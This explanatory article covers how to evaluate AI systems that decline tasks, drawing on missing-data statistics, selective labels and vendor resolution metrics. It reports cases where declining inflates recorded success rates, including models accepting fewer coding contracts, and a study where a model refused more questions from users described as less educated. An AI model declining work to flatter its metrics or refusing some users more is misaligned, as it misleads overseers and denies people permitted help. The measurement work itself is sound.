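# Counterfactual evaluation of tasks and users an AI system declined

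## How declined cases raise an AI system's recorded success rate

Many AI systems decline some of the cases they receive. A customer-support agent hands some conversations to a human colleague, an image classifier returns "unsure" instead of a label, and a coding agent may turn down a job that it predicts it will fail. Designers include this option because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. But a success rate computed from the system's own records covers only the cases it took on. Counterfactual evaluation is the attempt to estimate what the rate would have been if the system had taken on the declined cases too.

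An *offered case* is any task or user that reached the system. A *declined case* is an offered case that the system refused, deflected, handed off or abandoned before producing a gradable result. *Coverage* is the share of offered cases that the system accepted, and the *recorded success rate* is successes divided by accepted cases.

When an AI system declines a case, no one observes whether it would have succeeded. Something else usually happens to the case, such as a person answering the customer or the customer giving up, but this *fallback outcome* is evidence about the person or the customer, not the system. Recording the case as a failure is therefore a guess. If the result is left blank instead, a reader who takes the recorded success rate to describe all tasks is assuming that the declined cases would have gone as well as the accepted ones, which is also a guess.

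Take an invented log of 10,000 offered tasks. The system accepted 7,000 of them and succeeded on 6,650, and it declined the other 3,000. Coverage is 70% and the recorded success rate is 95%. The *counterfactual success rate*, which is the rate the system would have had on all 10,000 tasks if it could not decline, follows from an identity:

counterfactual success rate = coverage × success on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × success that declined cases would have had

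The first product can be calculated from the log as 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The second depends on how often the system would have succeeded on the declined tasks, which is unknown. If it would have succeeded on 40% of those 3,000 tasks, or 1,200, it would have completed 7,850 tasks out of 10,000, or 78.5%. Nothing in the log supports the 40% figure, and every method of counterfactual evaluation aims to replace it with a better estimate.

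The recorded rate exceeds the counterfactual rate by (1 − coverage) × (success on accepted cases − success that declined cases would have had). For this log, the gap is 0.30 × 0.55, or 16.5 percentage points. If a system declined cases at random, the gap would be zero on average, however many it declined. If it sent every refund request to a person, and refund requests were its easiest cases, its recorded rate would be lower than its counterfactual rate. Declining therefore inflates the recorded rate only when the system tends to decline the cases it is more likely to fail, as a sensible system does.

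### Declining more, with the same skill

A second hypothetical system receives 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. It succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks it attempts and 50% of the hard ones. Its operator can adjust how often it attempts hard tasks, and changes nothing else.

| Hard tasks declined | Tasks accepted | Successes | Recorded success rate | Counterfactual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
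| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 70% |
| 400 | 600 | 500 | 83% | 70% |
| 500 | 500 | 450 | 90% | 70% |

The recorded rate climbs by 20 points while users get 250 fewer finished tasks.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports a similar result with real models. The experiment offered models contracts for single Python tasks, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. A model saw nine contracts in a row, along with its earlier results, and the experiment ran 512 such series. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve the next one, so the counterfactual success rate was 50% by design. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024 version) cut its acceptances sharply, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it was offered. Its profits rose, but it got no better at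 distinguishing tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. The researchers measured this by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model assigns higher confidence to a solvable task than to an unsolvable one, with 0.5 for guessing. GPT 4.1 improved slightly on that measure, but it kept accepting at almost the same rate and earned about nothing.

Barkan and colleagues attribute the gains of the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 mainly to accepting fewer contracts. They report profit, but it can be used to infer changes in the recorded success rate. Each accepted contract earns or loses one dollar, so profit per offered contract equals the acceptance rate times (2 × recorded success rate − 1). If profit is positive and grows while acceptance falls, the recorded success rate must have risen. Turning down a losing contract was the right decision, and the higher rate would accurately describe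 the accepted contracts, misleading only readers who took it as a sign of better coding.

Changing how a metric is defined can also raise the recorded success rate, even if the system's behaviour stays the same. In the summer of 2026 Intercom redefined the metrics for Fin, its customer-support agent, and published a worked example. Out of 1,000 conversations, Fin was active in 750, had the opportunity to answer in 500, and resolved 250. The old definition gave a resolution rate of 250 out of 750, or 33%. The new definition excludes conversations in which Fin had no opportunity to answer, so the rate becomes 250 out of 500, or 50%. Intercom calls this a truer reflection of performance. Its reasons for exclusion include usage limits, escalation rules in the agent's configuration, and visitors who type "Hi" and never ask anything. Its claim has some basis, since the visitors who never ask anything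 shouldn't count against the agent's skill.

Intercom also reports an automation rate, resolved conversations divided by all conversations, which stays at 25% under both definitions. This rate equals coverage times recorded success rate, the first product in the identity, and is 66.5% for the 10,000-task log. Because it counts every declined case as a failure, declining cannot raise it, but it understates the skill of a system that declines work it could have done.

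How much the difference matters depends on what hangs on the number. Pay increasingly does. According to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves and nothing for the others, and OpenAI has reportedly begun billing some large customers only for completed jobs, a report that TNW could not verify. (Intercom's own help page for Fin lists handoffs among the outcomes it bills for, so the accounts of its pricing differ.)

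Payment per success does not reward a high success rate in itself. A declined task and a failed one both earn nothing, but the failed one also uses computing time. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of carrying out the task, though it acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. Under that model, with a price of $0.99 per success and a hypothetical cost of $0.20 per attempt, the agent gains by declining a task only if its chance of success is below about 20%.

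Reputation gives vendors a stronger incentive to decline tasks if buyers compare them by recorded success rate. A vendor can then improve its standing by declining any task with below-average odds of success, and in the extreme case its system accepts one certain task and reports 100%. The incentive from training depends on how the reward is defined. A reward of +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for declining, like the payoffs in the contract experiment, favours declining only those tasks with less than even odds. A reward equal to average success over *attempted* tasks favours declining more and more tasks until only those most likely to succeed are left.

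### Potential outcomes and missing data

In the potential-outcomes framework, which Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s, every offered case has an outcome under acceptance, whether or not the system accepted it. Let S be 1 if an attempt would succeed and 0 if it would fail, and let R be 1 if the system declines the case and 0 if it accepts. S is defined for all 10,000 tasks in the log, but the evaluator sees it only for the 7,000 where R = 0. The recorded success rate is E[S | R = 0], the average of S over accepted cases, and the counterfactual success rate is E[S], the average over all cases.

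In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) applied this notation to classifiers that may withhold a prediction. They call the two quantities the selective score and the counterfactual score. Their motivating example is a buyer choosing between two image-classification services. Each has a free version that abstains on some images and a paid version that answers everything, and the buyer can test only the free versions. The better paid service is the one with the higher E[S], but the free versions' success rates on the images they answered may rank the two services in the wrong order.

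In 2017, Condessa and colleagues proposed a score that treats declined tasks in the opposite way, crediting a classifier for the wrong answers it withholds as well as the right answers it gives. On the invented log, assuming 40% of the declined tasks were solvable, this score is (6,650 + 1,800) / 10,000, or 84.5%. If none were solvable, it would rise to 96.5%, while the counterfactual success rate would drop to 66.5%. Choe and colleagues accept that this score is relevant to training a system when to abstain, but object to it where someone may later use the hidden predictions, for instance as a backup. Neither score shows whether the refusals were right, since that doesn't depend only on whether the system would probably have succeeded.

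Evaluators can treat declined cases as missing data and use Rubin's theory, which distinguishes three situations, to determine when the accepted cases can represent them.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when the declined cases are a uniformly random subset of the offered ones. For example, a support agent with a fixed capacity might decline a random third of its conversations without reading them. The recorded success rate is then a fair estimate of the rate across all offered cases, so the 95% in the log would need no correction. Choe and colleagues call this case unrealistic for abstaining classifiers, which are designed to decline cases selectively.

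Outcomes are *missing at random* when, among cases with the same recorded features, acceptance is unrelated to how the attempt would turn out. The name is confusing because accepted and declined cases can still differ overall, as long as the recorded features account for the difference. For example, the second invented system declined 400 hard tasks at one setting. If its log marks each task as easy or hard, and it chose the 100 hard tasks it accepted at random, then the 50% success rate on those 100 tasks should roughly hold for the other 400. Adding those 200 estimated successes to the 500 recorded ones gives 700 out of 1,000, the correct 70%. This calculation is impossible at the setting where the system declined all 500 hard tasks, because no hard task has a recorded outcome. The method requires every kind of case to have some chance of acceptance, a condition called positivity.

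Outcomes are *missing not at random* when acceptance depends on an unrecorded factor that is also related to success. For example, a coding agent might open a repository, find that half the tests already fail, and decline the task, while the log records only the text of the request. Among requests with identical wording, the agent accepted the ones with tidy repositories, so its success on those is a poor guide to how it would have done on the ones it declined.

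Choe and colleagues prove that missing at random holds whenever the evaluation data are independent of the classifier's training data, because the correct label then cannot influence the classifier's decision to abstain. The result is more limited for language models and agents because it conditions on the entire input and assumes one fixed prediction per input. An evaluator who kept only a task category cannot condition on the entire input. If a language model samples a draft and declines because the draft is poor, its decision depends on how that particular draft turned out, so the condition can fail even when the evaluator has the full prompt. For agents that abandon work midway, it seems safer to start by assuming that outcomes are missing not at random.

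### The same problem in medicine, lending and bail

Medical statisticians met this problem decades before anyone graded an AI agent. A cheap diagnostic test is judged against a definitive one, such as a biopsy, but doctors mostly send patients for biopsy when the cheap test is positive. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the cheap test catches 80. Doctors refer every patient with a positive result and a random tenth of those with a negative one. Biopsy then confirms the 80 and only 2 of the 20 missed cases, so the test appears to catch 80 out of 82, or 98%. This is called *verification bias*. Begg and Greenes published an early correction in 1983, which in this example scales the 2 back up to 20. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction uses only how often disease is found among verified patients with positive results and among those with negative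 results. If doctors also base referrals on other information about the patient, even the test's predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that prove correct) are affected.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram whether a patient would need a stent or bypass, using patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization. The models reached an AUROC between 0.740 and 0.770 among such patients, but only between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, where guessing would score 0.5. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because untested patients have no catheterization result and the researchers had to use major cardiac events within 30 days instead. They give a plausible explanation for the low scores. Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram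 for the invasive test only when something else alarms them, such as symptoms that are not in the model's data. A normal electrocardiogram can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model that learns this association will rank untested patients backwards.

Sometimes the decision makes the missing outcome permanently unknowable. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, events such as the withdrawal of life support made it impossible to learn whether they would have recovered. The researchers used estimates from three to five clinical experts per patient, which they treated as beliefs rather than outcomes. A declined coding task is usually easier to evaluate, since someone can still give it to the model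 later.

Lenders face this problem because they never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a deliberately extreme example to show that the missing outcomes also corrupt learning. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only a group that makes up a tenth of them. Retraining on all applicants would remove the model's preference between the groups, but retraining on only the accepted ones pushes that preference to the largest value the model allows, because every loan the lender made was repaid. An AI system that learns only from the tasks it accepted could similarly come to decline a whole category of work.

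The general name for this problem, *selective labels*, came from criminal justice. Selective labels are data in which an earlier decision determines which cases have an observed outcome. In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues published *The Selective Labels Problem*, about algorithms that predict whether a defendant released on bail will fail to return to court. That outcome exists only for defendants whom a judge released. The paper also proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate with data collected under the decision system one wants to improve.

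In the bail setting, however, the judge's decisions determine which outcomes are observed, and the evaluator grades an algorithm. When an AI system declines tasks, the system being evaluated also determines which outcomes are observed. A new version of the model may therefore change which tasks it declines as well as how often it succeeds at the tasks it attempts, and a rise in the recorded success rate from 95% to 97% after an upgrade could reflect either change.

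## Recording every task and user, and choosing what to estimate

A buyer considering an upgraded system may want to know whether the new version is more skilled, or only whether customers will get more finished work. These questions can have different answers and require outcomes from different cases, so an evaluator has to choose which quantity to estimate before checking that the log can support the estimate.

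### Five quantities and the decisions they serve

The values below come from the invented log of 10,000 tasks. We still assume that the system would have succeeded on 40% of the 3,000 declined tasks. We now also assume that staff took over the declined tasks and solved 90% of them.

| Quantity | Value in the invented log | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all offered cases | 78.5% | Whether to run the system with no option to decline |
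| Success on declined cases only | 40% | Whether the system turns away work it could do |
| Gain or loss against the fallback outcome | 1,500 fewer finished tasks if the system had attempted the declined ones | Whether to keep sending those cases to staff |
| Value of a different acceptance rule | 200 fewer finished tasks if the system took on 1,000 more | Where to set the threshold for declining |
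| Difference between two systems | 350 more finished tasks than a rival | Which system to buy, or whether to release an upgrade |

Success on all offered cases matters to someone who plans to run the system where nobody can take over, such as on a night shift. Success on declined cases is more useful to a developer because it measures how many declined tasks the system could have completed, here 1,200 of the 3,000 it declined. Declining may still have been right, since attempting all 3,000 would also have produced 1,800 failures.

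Whether declining helped the user depends on the fallback. Let F be 1 if the fallback solves a declined case and 0 if it doesn't. S is again the result of the system's own attempt, so the gain from attempting the case is S − F. Staff solved 2,700 of the declined tasks and the system would have solved 1,200, so having the system attempt them instead would have left 1,500 fewer solved. If the fallback had been a help page that solved only 600, declining would have left 600 fewer solved than attempting. Where failures do damage or staff time is expensive, the evaluator can replace S and F with values, such as +1 for a correct refund and −5 for a refund sent to the wrong person.

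The same arithmetic gives the value of a different acceptance rule. Write R for the current decision (1 for decline) and R′ for the decision under the new rule. The average change in finished tasks per offered case is

E[(R − R′) × (S − F)]

which is zero wherever the two rules agree. Suppose a lower confidence threshold would admit 1,000 of the 3,000 declined tasks, and the system would succeed on 700 of them. The recorded success rate would fall to 7,350 out of 8,000, or 91.9%. If the help page would have solved 200 of those tasks, users gain 500. If staff would have solved 900, users lose 200, and the operator has to decide whether relieving staff of 1,000 tasks is worth that. The evaluator needs outcomes only for the 1,000 tasks on which the rules differ, so this quantity is often cheaper to estimate than success on every declined case.

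The same data can favor either of two systems, depending on the measure. Suppose a rival, offered the same 10,000 tasks, accepts 9,000 and succeeds on 8,100. Its recorded rate is 90%, five points lower, but with no fallback it finishes 1,450 more tasks. If staff who solve 90% of what they receive take the declined tasks, the first system's total is 9,350 finished tasks and the rival's is 9,000. A buyer should compare the systems using the fallback they will actually have. A researcher who cares only about skill should compare success on all offered tasks.

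All five quantities are averages over some population, so the evaluator has to decide which cases belong in it. A support agent should not complete a request for another customer's address, so "success" has no useful meaning there. Such cases should stay in the log but be left out of the average. The evaluator should write the exclusion rule without looking at what the system did, because a rule such as "exclude every conversation that the agent escalated" would automatically remove declined cases. In *FilingLoop*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for AI agents that review and revise company filings. They fixed eligibility before running any agent, accepted 380 of 412 historical review rounds, and kept the other 32 in exclusion records.

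### What the log has to hold

Logging should start at the first point where a case reaches the service, ahead of any filter or router.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Case identifier, user identifier, time |
| Features | Everything the system saw when it decided, including conversation history, files and available tools |
| Version | Model, prompt, thresholds, routing and escalation rules |
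| Acceptance probability | The number, if the operator set it; otherwise "unknown" |
| Decision | Accepted, or the form of decline, its stage and its reason |
| Outcome | The grade, who or what gave it, and when |
| Fallback outcome | Who or what took over, the result, and the time it needed |

The evaluator should record each task's features as they were when the system decided whether to accept it. A coding agent may decline a task because of the state of a repository that developers change an hour later, so the evaluator should store a copy or the exact revision. The evaluator should also record the task type. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects accepted 84% of AI agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance improvements, so a system that switched from performance improvements to documentation would look better with no gain in skill. Details that arise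 after the decision, such as the length of the conversation, should go in separate fields, because declining changes them.

Evaluators can easily confuse the acceptance probability with the model's confidence. If a system accepts only cases in which its confidence exceeds 0.8, a case with a confidence of 0.79 has an acceptance probability of zero. The acceptance probability is strictly between 0 and 1 only when the decision is partly random, and the evaluator knows its exact value only when the operator designed that randomness.

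Storing raw events is also safer than storing a vendor's labels, because vendors change what the labels mean. Intercom's standard dashboards for Fin moved to a new definition of resolution rate in July 2026, while existing custom reports kept the old one, so a customer can have two resolution rates for the same month. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says the company will relabel up to two years of past conversations under its new categories. Ada, another vendor of customer-service agents, plans to change its assessment gradually from 10 November 2026 and, according to its *Resolution rate optimization*, will leave past conversations as they are. A trend line built on such labels can jump on the day of the change, or its values for past months can change.

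Evaluators should grade the fallback outcome by the same standard as the system's own work. Staff may close a ticket without solving the problem, and counting every closed ticket as a success would make declining look better than it is.

### Declines that do not look like refusals

Searching a log for refusal messages will find only some of the declined cases. For example, a support agent can send a link to a help page, and the customer then leaves. Microsoft counts a session as resolved if the user sees the question "Did that answer your question?" and doesn't respond. Zendesk's deflection rate covers every conversation that does not end in escalation, including those that end with the agent's default reply. In a customer story published by OpenAI, Ada's product chief Mike Gozzo said that many products, including Ada's, could easily keep 80–100% of inquiries away from human staff, but that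 the experiences in the transcripts were "quite poor".

Clarifying questions can have the same effect. An agent may keep asking for details until the customer gives up without an answer. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer does not reply, the conversation closes with no resolution state. Intercom customers who connect to Fin through one of its programming interfaces get no resolution or escalation event either, so they have to find these conversations by looking for ones that have neither event. Some of the questions will have been necessary, so an evaluator can code these cases separately, as "user left before any answer", and have someone read a sample to judge how many the agent could have answered with the information it already had.

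If the customer instead leaves after an answer and stays silent for 24 hours, Intercom assumes a resolution. The customer behaves much the same in both situations, but what Intercom records depends on whether Fin's last message was a question or an answer.

When an AI system accepts a task but delivers only part of it, the accepted case hides a decline. A coding agent, for example, might fix two of three bugs and report that it has finished. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues split each comment from the regulator into separate requirements. Their best agent met 27.96% of the requirements but fully resolved only 20.75% of the comments. The denominator included problems that an agent never discovered, so an agent could not raise its score by overlooking work. For a production log, it is reasonable to count either requirements or whole tasks, as long as the evaluator chooses before seeing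 the results.

Declined cases are hardest to recover when they disappear before logging starts. A usage limit, spam filter or router can turn a request away before any record of it exists. Users can also leave before making a request. Ada's *Performance reports* separates conversations that a user opened from those in which the user sent a message, and Salesforce tracks sessions in which a customer left before asking anything.

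On a marketplace, the system filters jobs by choosing which ones to bid on. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a gig economy in which language models bid for listed jobs and received a performance score only for jobs they won. GPT-OSS-120B had a win rate of 92.6% and GPT-5 had a win rate of 58.9%, yet their market shares were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.2%. To measure coverage here, the evaluator has to log every listing the agent could have bid on and separate the jobs it passed over from those it lost to a rival.

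Comparing the log with an independent count of arrivals, such as the web server's, catches many gaps. Successes, failures and every form of decline should add up to that count. In the invented log, 6,650 + 350 + 3,000 = 10,000. If the server had counted 11,200 requests, 1,200 of them would never have been logged.

### Three denominators, three success rates

Customer-service vendors use similar names for measures with different denominators.

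| Vendor | What counts as a resolution | What the vendor divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | The customer confirms, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Conversations that Fin had the opportunity to answer |
| Ada | A model judges the conversation relevant, accurate and safe, and no handoff occurred | Resolved plus not resolved conversations |
| Zendesk | The agent handles a meaningful request with no human involvement | All conversations, including small talk and escalations |

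Suppose the 10,000 invented tasks are support conversations and all three vendors agree on the 6,650 resolutions. The 3,000 declined cases are 1,000 greetings with no question after them and 2,000 conversations that an escalation rule sent to staff before the agent could answer. Zendesk's formula divides by all 10,000 and gives 66.5%. Ada's updated assessment will exclude such greetings but count handoffs as not resolved, so it divides by 9,000 and gives 73.9%. Intercom's formula leaves out both groups, so it divides by 7,000 and gives 95%.

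Unlike the greetings, the escalated conversations contain real requests. Whether they belong in the denominator depends on why the company wrote the escalation rule. If a company forbids its agent to discuss legal complaints, those handoffs don't measure the agent's skill. But if it wrote the rule because the agent kept failing at legal complaints, excluding them hides the weakness. Intercom now reports the reason for each escalation, so a customer can distinguish the two cases.

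The numerator can also change, depending on what counts as a resolution. Until May 2026, Zendesk counted only verified resolutions, which had additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. It now also counts contained resolutions, in which the agent handled the request and no person was involved. If 4,000 of the 6,650 resolutions were verified, the published rate would have risen from 40% to 66.5% without any conversation changing. Zendesk tells customers to expect an increase, and it still bills only for verified resolutions.

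A rate is hard to use without its denominator. Tableau reports in a single sentence that Salesforce's support agent resolves "more than 85%" of support requests and has a resolution rate of "nearly 80%".

The usual measure for coding agents is the merge rate, the share of an agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the project accepts. This rate depends heavily on what happens before a pull request is opened. Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard of public GitHub activity, put the merge rate at 93.4% for OpenAI Codex and 77.4% for GitHub Copilot in a copy from May 2026. It warns against reading these as quality scores, because Codex opened a pull request only after a person had approved the work, while Copilot opened drafts without approval. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and produce 55 changes that a project would merge. If the first agent opens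 all 100 as pull requests, its merge rate is 55%. If the second agent's user discards 40 bad drafts first, its merge rate is 55 out of 60, or 92%.

Logicstar also divides by closed pull requests, because it considers open ones neither successes nor failures. Dividing its counts by all pull requests, open and closed, gives 86.6% for Codex and 62.5% for Copilot, which widens the gap from 16 points to 24.

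Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced who started the work in 29,585 pull requests. For Cursor, Devin and Copilot, the agent made the first commit in at least 96% of cases. For OpenAI's tools and Claude Code, a person made it in at least 95.6%. They point out that a high acceptance rate for the second group may reflect people choosing which work to submit. Their own sample is also selective, because they dropped pull requests with no recorded merge or closure, including 2,107 of Copilot's 4,971. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* kept such requests in nearly the same dataset and found a Copilot merge rate of 43.0%. If Chung and Hassan's filter kept all of those merged requests, the merge rate among the remaining Copilot requests would be about 75%.

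Another analysis of that dataset, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), kept only closed pull requests with a permissive licence and a review or comment from someone other than the creator, which reduced the sample from 33,596 to 7,156. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), which uses the same dataset, reports every outcome, with 71.5% merged, 21.6% closed without merging and 6.9% still open, so readers can compute whichever rate they need. But no choice of denominator recovers the drafts that never became pull requests. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) acknowledges that Git records omit the prompts and revisions on a developer's own machine.

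Merge rates can differ mainly for reasons other than the denominator. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* lists a rate of 43.3% for Google's agent Jules, while Logicstar's dashboard lists 93.0%. Logicstar's counts still give about 87% when the rate is calculated over all opened requests. The two trackers may cover different periods or identify an agent's work differently, and a buyer would have to find out why the rates differ before using either one.

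Diagnostic AI declines a case when it cannot read the image. Suppose 100 patients have an eye disease and 900 do not, and the software cannot read the images of 10 of the sick patients and 40 of the healthy ones. Among patients with readable images, it detects the disease in 81 of the 90 who have it and correctly rules it out in 774 of the 860 who do not, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If researchers count unreadable images of sick patients as misses, sensitivity falls to 81%. If the clinic refers everyone with an unreadable image to a specialist, researchers can count those images as positive results, which gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 86%.

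A trial can make the choice visible by reporting readability as a separate result. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) did this in their pivotal trial of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease. They reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and an "imageability" rate of 96.1%, meaning that 819 of 852 participants had usable results. Imageability is another name for coverage, and the sensitivity applies only to participants whose images the software could read.

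### Users as a separate unit

High coverage of tasks can hide low coverage of users. Suppose one company sends 900 tasks and the system accepts them all, while 100 individuals send one task each and the system declines half. Coverage is 95% of tasks but only about 50% of users (51 of 101). An evaluator who wants to know how the service treats people should compute each user's rate and then average over users.

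When a system turns away a user, the tasks that user would have sent are never logged. If it blocks 50 accounts that would each have sent 40 tasks, 2,000 tasks are missing, and the log holds at most 50 refusals. The evaluator can estimate the number of missing tasks from the blocked users' earlier activity or from similar users who stayed, but both estimates are guesses.

Users who stop asking distort the record more gradually. Suppose 100 users each send six easy tasks and four hard ones a month to a system that declines every hard task. Coverage starts at 60%. If half of the users learn not to send hard tasks, the system receives 800 tasks a month and still accepts the same 600, so coverage rises to 75%. To detect this, the evaluator should follow a fixed group of users from their first contact, including those who become inactive, and record how many tasks of each type they send over time.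 If the operator randomly assigned users to different acceptance rules, comparing the groups would show how much of the decline in requests the refusals caused.

People who expect a refusal may also bypass the system. Salesforce recently began to count separately the customers who ask for a human as soon as a session starts, and it describes them as a small percentage. Some may prefer a person, while others may have tried the agent before without success. Distinguishing between them requires a user identifier that persists across sessions.

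The same identifier links repeated attempts at one problem. An older Zendesk definition counted automated resolutions per conversation, not per user. Suppose a customer leaves two conversations without a useful answer and reaches a person in the third. A vendor that treats each silent departure as a resolution would count two of the three conversations as resolved, although the AI agent never solved the customer's problem. Intercom partly corrects for this by cancelling a resolution when the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

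Refusal rates can also differ between groups of users who ask for the same thing. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of a user before identical test questions. Claude 3 Opus declined almost 11% of the questions when the user was described as less educated and from abroad, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. The descriptions were artificial and the model dates from early 2024, so these figures are no substitute for testing a current system. The experiment is easy to repeat, and it holds the task constant, unlike a comparison of logged refusal rates between groups that ask for different tasks.

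Recorded success rates will not show such a difference. If a system accepts 90% of one group's tasks and 60% of another's, and succeeds on 95% of what it accepts from each, the recorded rates are identical. Yet the system completes 85.5% of the first group's tasks and 57% of the second's. Reporting coverage for each group shows this difference, and recording each group's fallback outcomes shows whether someone else completed the declined tasks.

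## What ordinary logs can show about declined cases

Even a complete log has no outcomes for declined cases, but it does limit what the system's success rate could have been if it had attempted every task. In the invented log, the system finished 6,650 of 10,000 tasks and declined 3,000. If it had attempted those 3,000 too, it would have finished between 6,650 tasks (if it failed them all) and 9,650 (if it solved them all). Its counterfactual success rate is therefore between 66.5% and 96.5%, whatever its reasons for declining.

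### Worst-case bounds

Econometricians call these limits worst-case bounds, and the approach goes back to Charles Manski's work on selectively observed data in 1989. For any log,

coverage × recorded success rate ≤ counterfactual success rate ≤ coverage × recorded success rate + (1 − coverage)

The range is as wide as the share of declined cases, 30 percentage points here, and logging more cases at the same coverage does not narrow it. If the evaluator treats the 10,000 tasks as a sample of future work, adding the usual 95% margins for sampling error widens the range only slightly, to 65.6%–96.9%.

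A wide range can still help with a decision. The rival system from the earlier comparison accepted 9,000 of the same tasks and succeeded on 8,100, so its counterfactual rate lies between 81% and 91%. The two ranges overlap, so the logs alone are not enough to rank the systems. But the first system would have to succeed on more than 48% of its declined tasks to beat the rival's worst case, and on more than 82% to beat its best case. A buyer who has read a few dozen of the declined tasks may be able to judge that the system would not have reached one of those success rates.

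The bounds are narrower for a change of acceptance rule, because only the newly accepted cases lack outcomes. D'Amour encountered the problem of missing outcomes as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. The repayment records could test the algorithm only on loans that the company's officers had approved. In the invented log, a lower threshold that admits 1,000 of the 3,000 declined tasks would bring the number of finished tasks to between 6,650 and 7,650, a range of 10 points instead of 30. If the evaluator also counts declining a task that would have succeeded as an error, and weights it at c times a failed attempt, the comparison shifts by 1 + c depending on whether each newly accepted task would succeed. With c at one half, the range is 15 points.

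The ranges for two options can also overlap when one is certainly better. Suppose two candidate rules would accept the same 1,000 previously declined tasks, and each would keep 6,000 of the tasks the system accepted before. The system succeeded on 5,900 of rule A's 6,000 and 5,700 of rule B's. Depending on how many of the declined tasks would succeed, A would finish between 5,900 and 6,900 tasks and B between 5,700 and 6,700. But the 1,000 unknown outcomes are the same under both rules, so A finishes 200 more tasks in every possible case.

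Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to the harder question of whether an algorithm offers the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of two groups. They compare the algorithm with all its competitors under every possible set of missing outcomes, using the same set for each comparison. If the algorithm falls short of the best trade-off under every set, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result applies when accuracy is measured by classification errors and fairness by equal decision rates. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its applications to real data are still in preparation.

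### Narrowing the range with a sensitivity assumption

If an evaluator assumes that declined tasks would succeed no more often than accepted ones, the top of the range falls from 96.5% to 95%. This assumption is plausible for a system that declines tasks it predicts it will fail, but wrong for a support agent that sends easy refund requests to staff. The bottom of the range stays at 66.5%. To raise it, the evaluator needs a *sensitivity assumption*, a stated limit on how much worse the declined cases would have gone than the accepted ones.

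It is better to set this limit within each type of task than across the whole log. Suppose the log marks each task as simple or hard. The system accepted 5,000 simple tasks and succeeded on 98% of them, and accepted 2,000 hard tasks and succeeded on 87.5%, which gives the same 6,650 successes. It declined 500 simple tasks and 2,500 hard ones. If the declined tasks had gone as well as accepted tasks of the same type, the counterfactual success rate would be 93.3%. This is below 95% because most of the declined tasks were hard. For each point by which the success rate on declined tasks would have been lower than on accepted tasks of the same type, the counterfactual rate falls by a further 0.3 points.

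| Largest shortfall the evaluator allows for declined tasks, compared with accepted tasks of the same type | Counterfactual success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 93.3% |
| 10 points | 90.3% to 93.3% |
| 30 points | 84.3% to 93.3% |
| 50 points | 78.3% to 93.3% |
| No assumption | 66.5% to 96.5% |

The log cannot confirm the chosen limit, so an evaluator needs another reason for it. If the system would have solved 40% of the declined tasks, the shortfall is about 49 points, and the first three rows all miss the true rate of 78.5%. An evaluator could compare the limit with the largest difference that any recorded feature makes to the success rate. Here simple and hard tasks differ by 10.5 points, so setting the limit at 10 points means assuming that everything the log left out matters no more than task type does. That seems too optimistic for an agent that inspects a repository before declining.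 Results from an earlier version that accepted more tasks, or a small audit of declined ones, would better justify a limit.

The evaluator should choose the limit before computing the result, and report the limit and the reason for it beside the worst-case range. Reporting the shortfall at which the decision would change also helps, because readers who disagree with the evaluator's limit can then apply their own. For example, a buyer who needs a counterfactual success rate of at least 85% can accept this system only if the shortfall is below about 28 points.

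### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It uses differences between deciders instead of assumptions about the declined cases.

1. Route cases at random among deciders who differ in strictness, so that each receives a similar mix.
2. Take the cases that went to the most lenient decider and keep the ones it accepted. All of these have outcomes.
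3. Rank them by risk using the candidate rule, and remove the riskiest until the share left equals the acceptance rate to be tested.
4. Count the failures among the cases left, and divide by all the cases that the lenient decider received.
5. Compare the result with the failure rate, over all its cases, of a stricter decider that accepts the same share.

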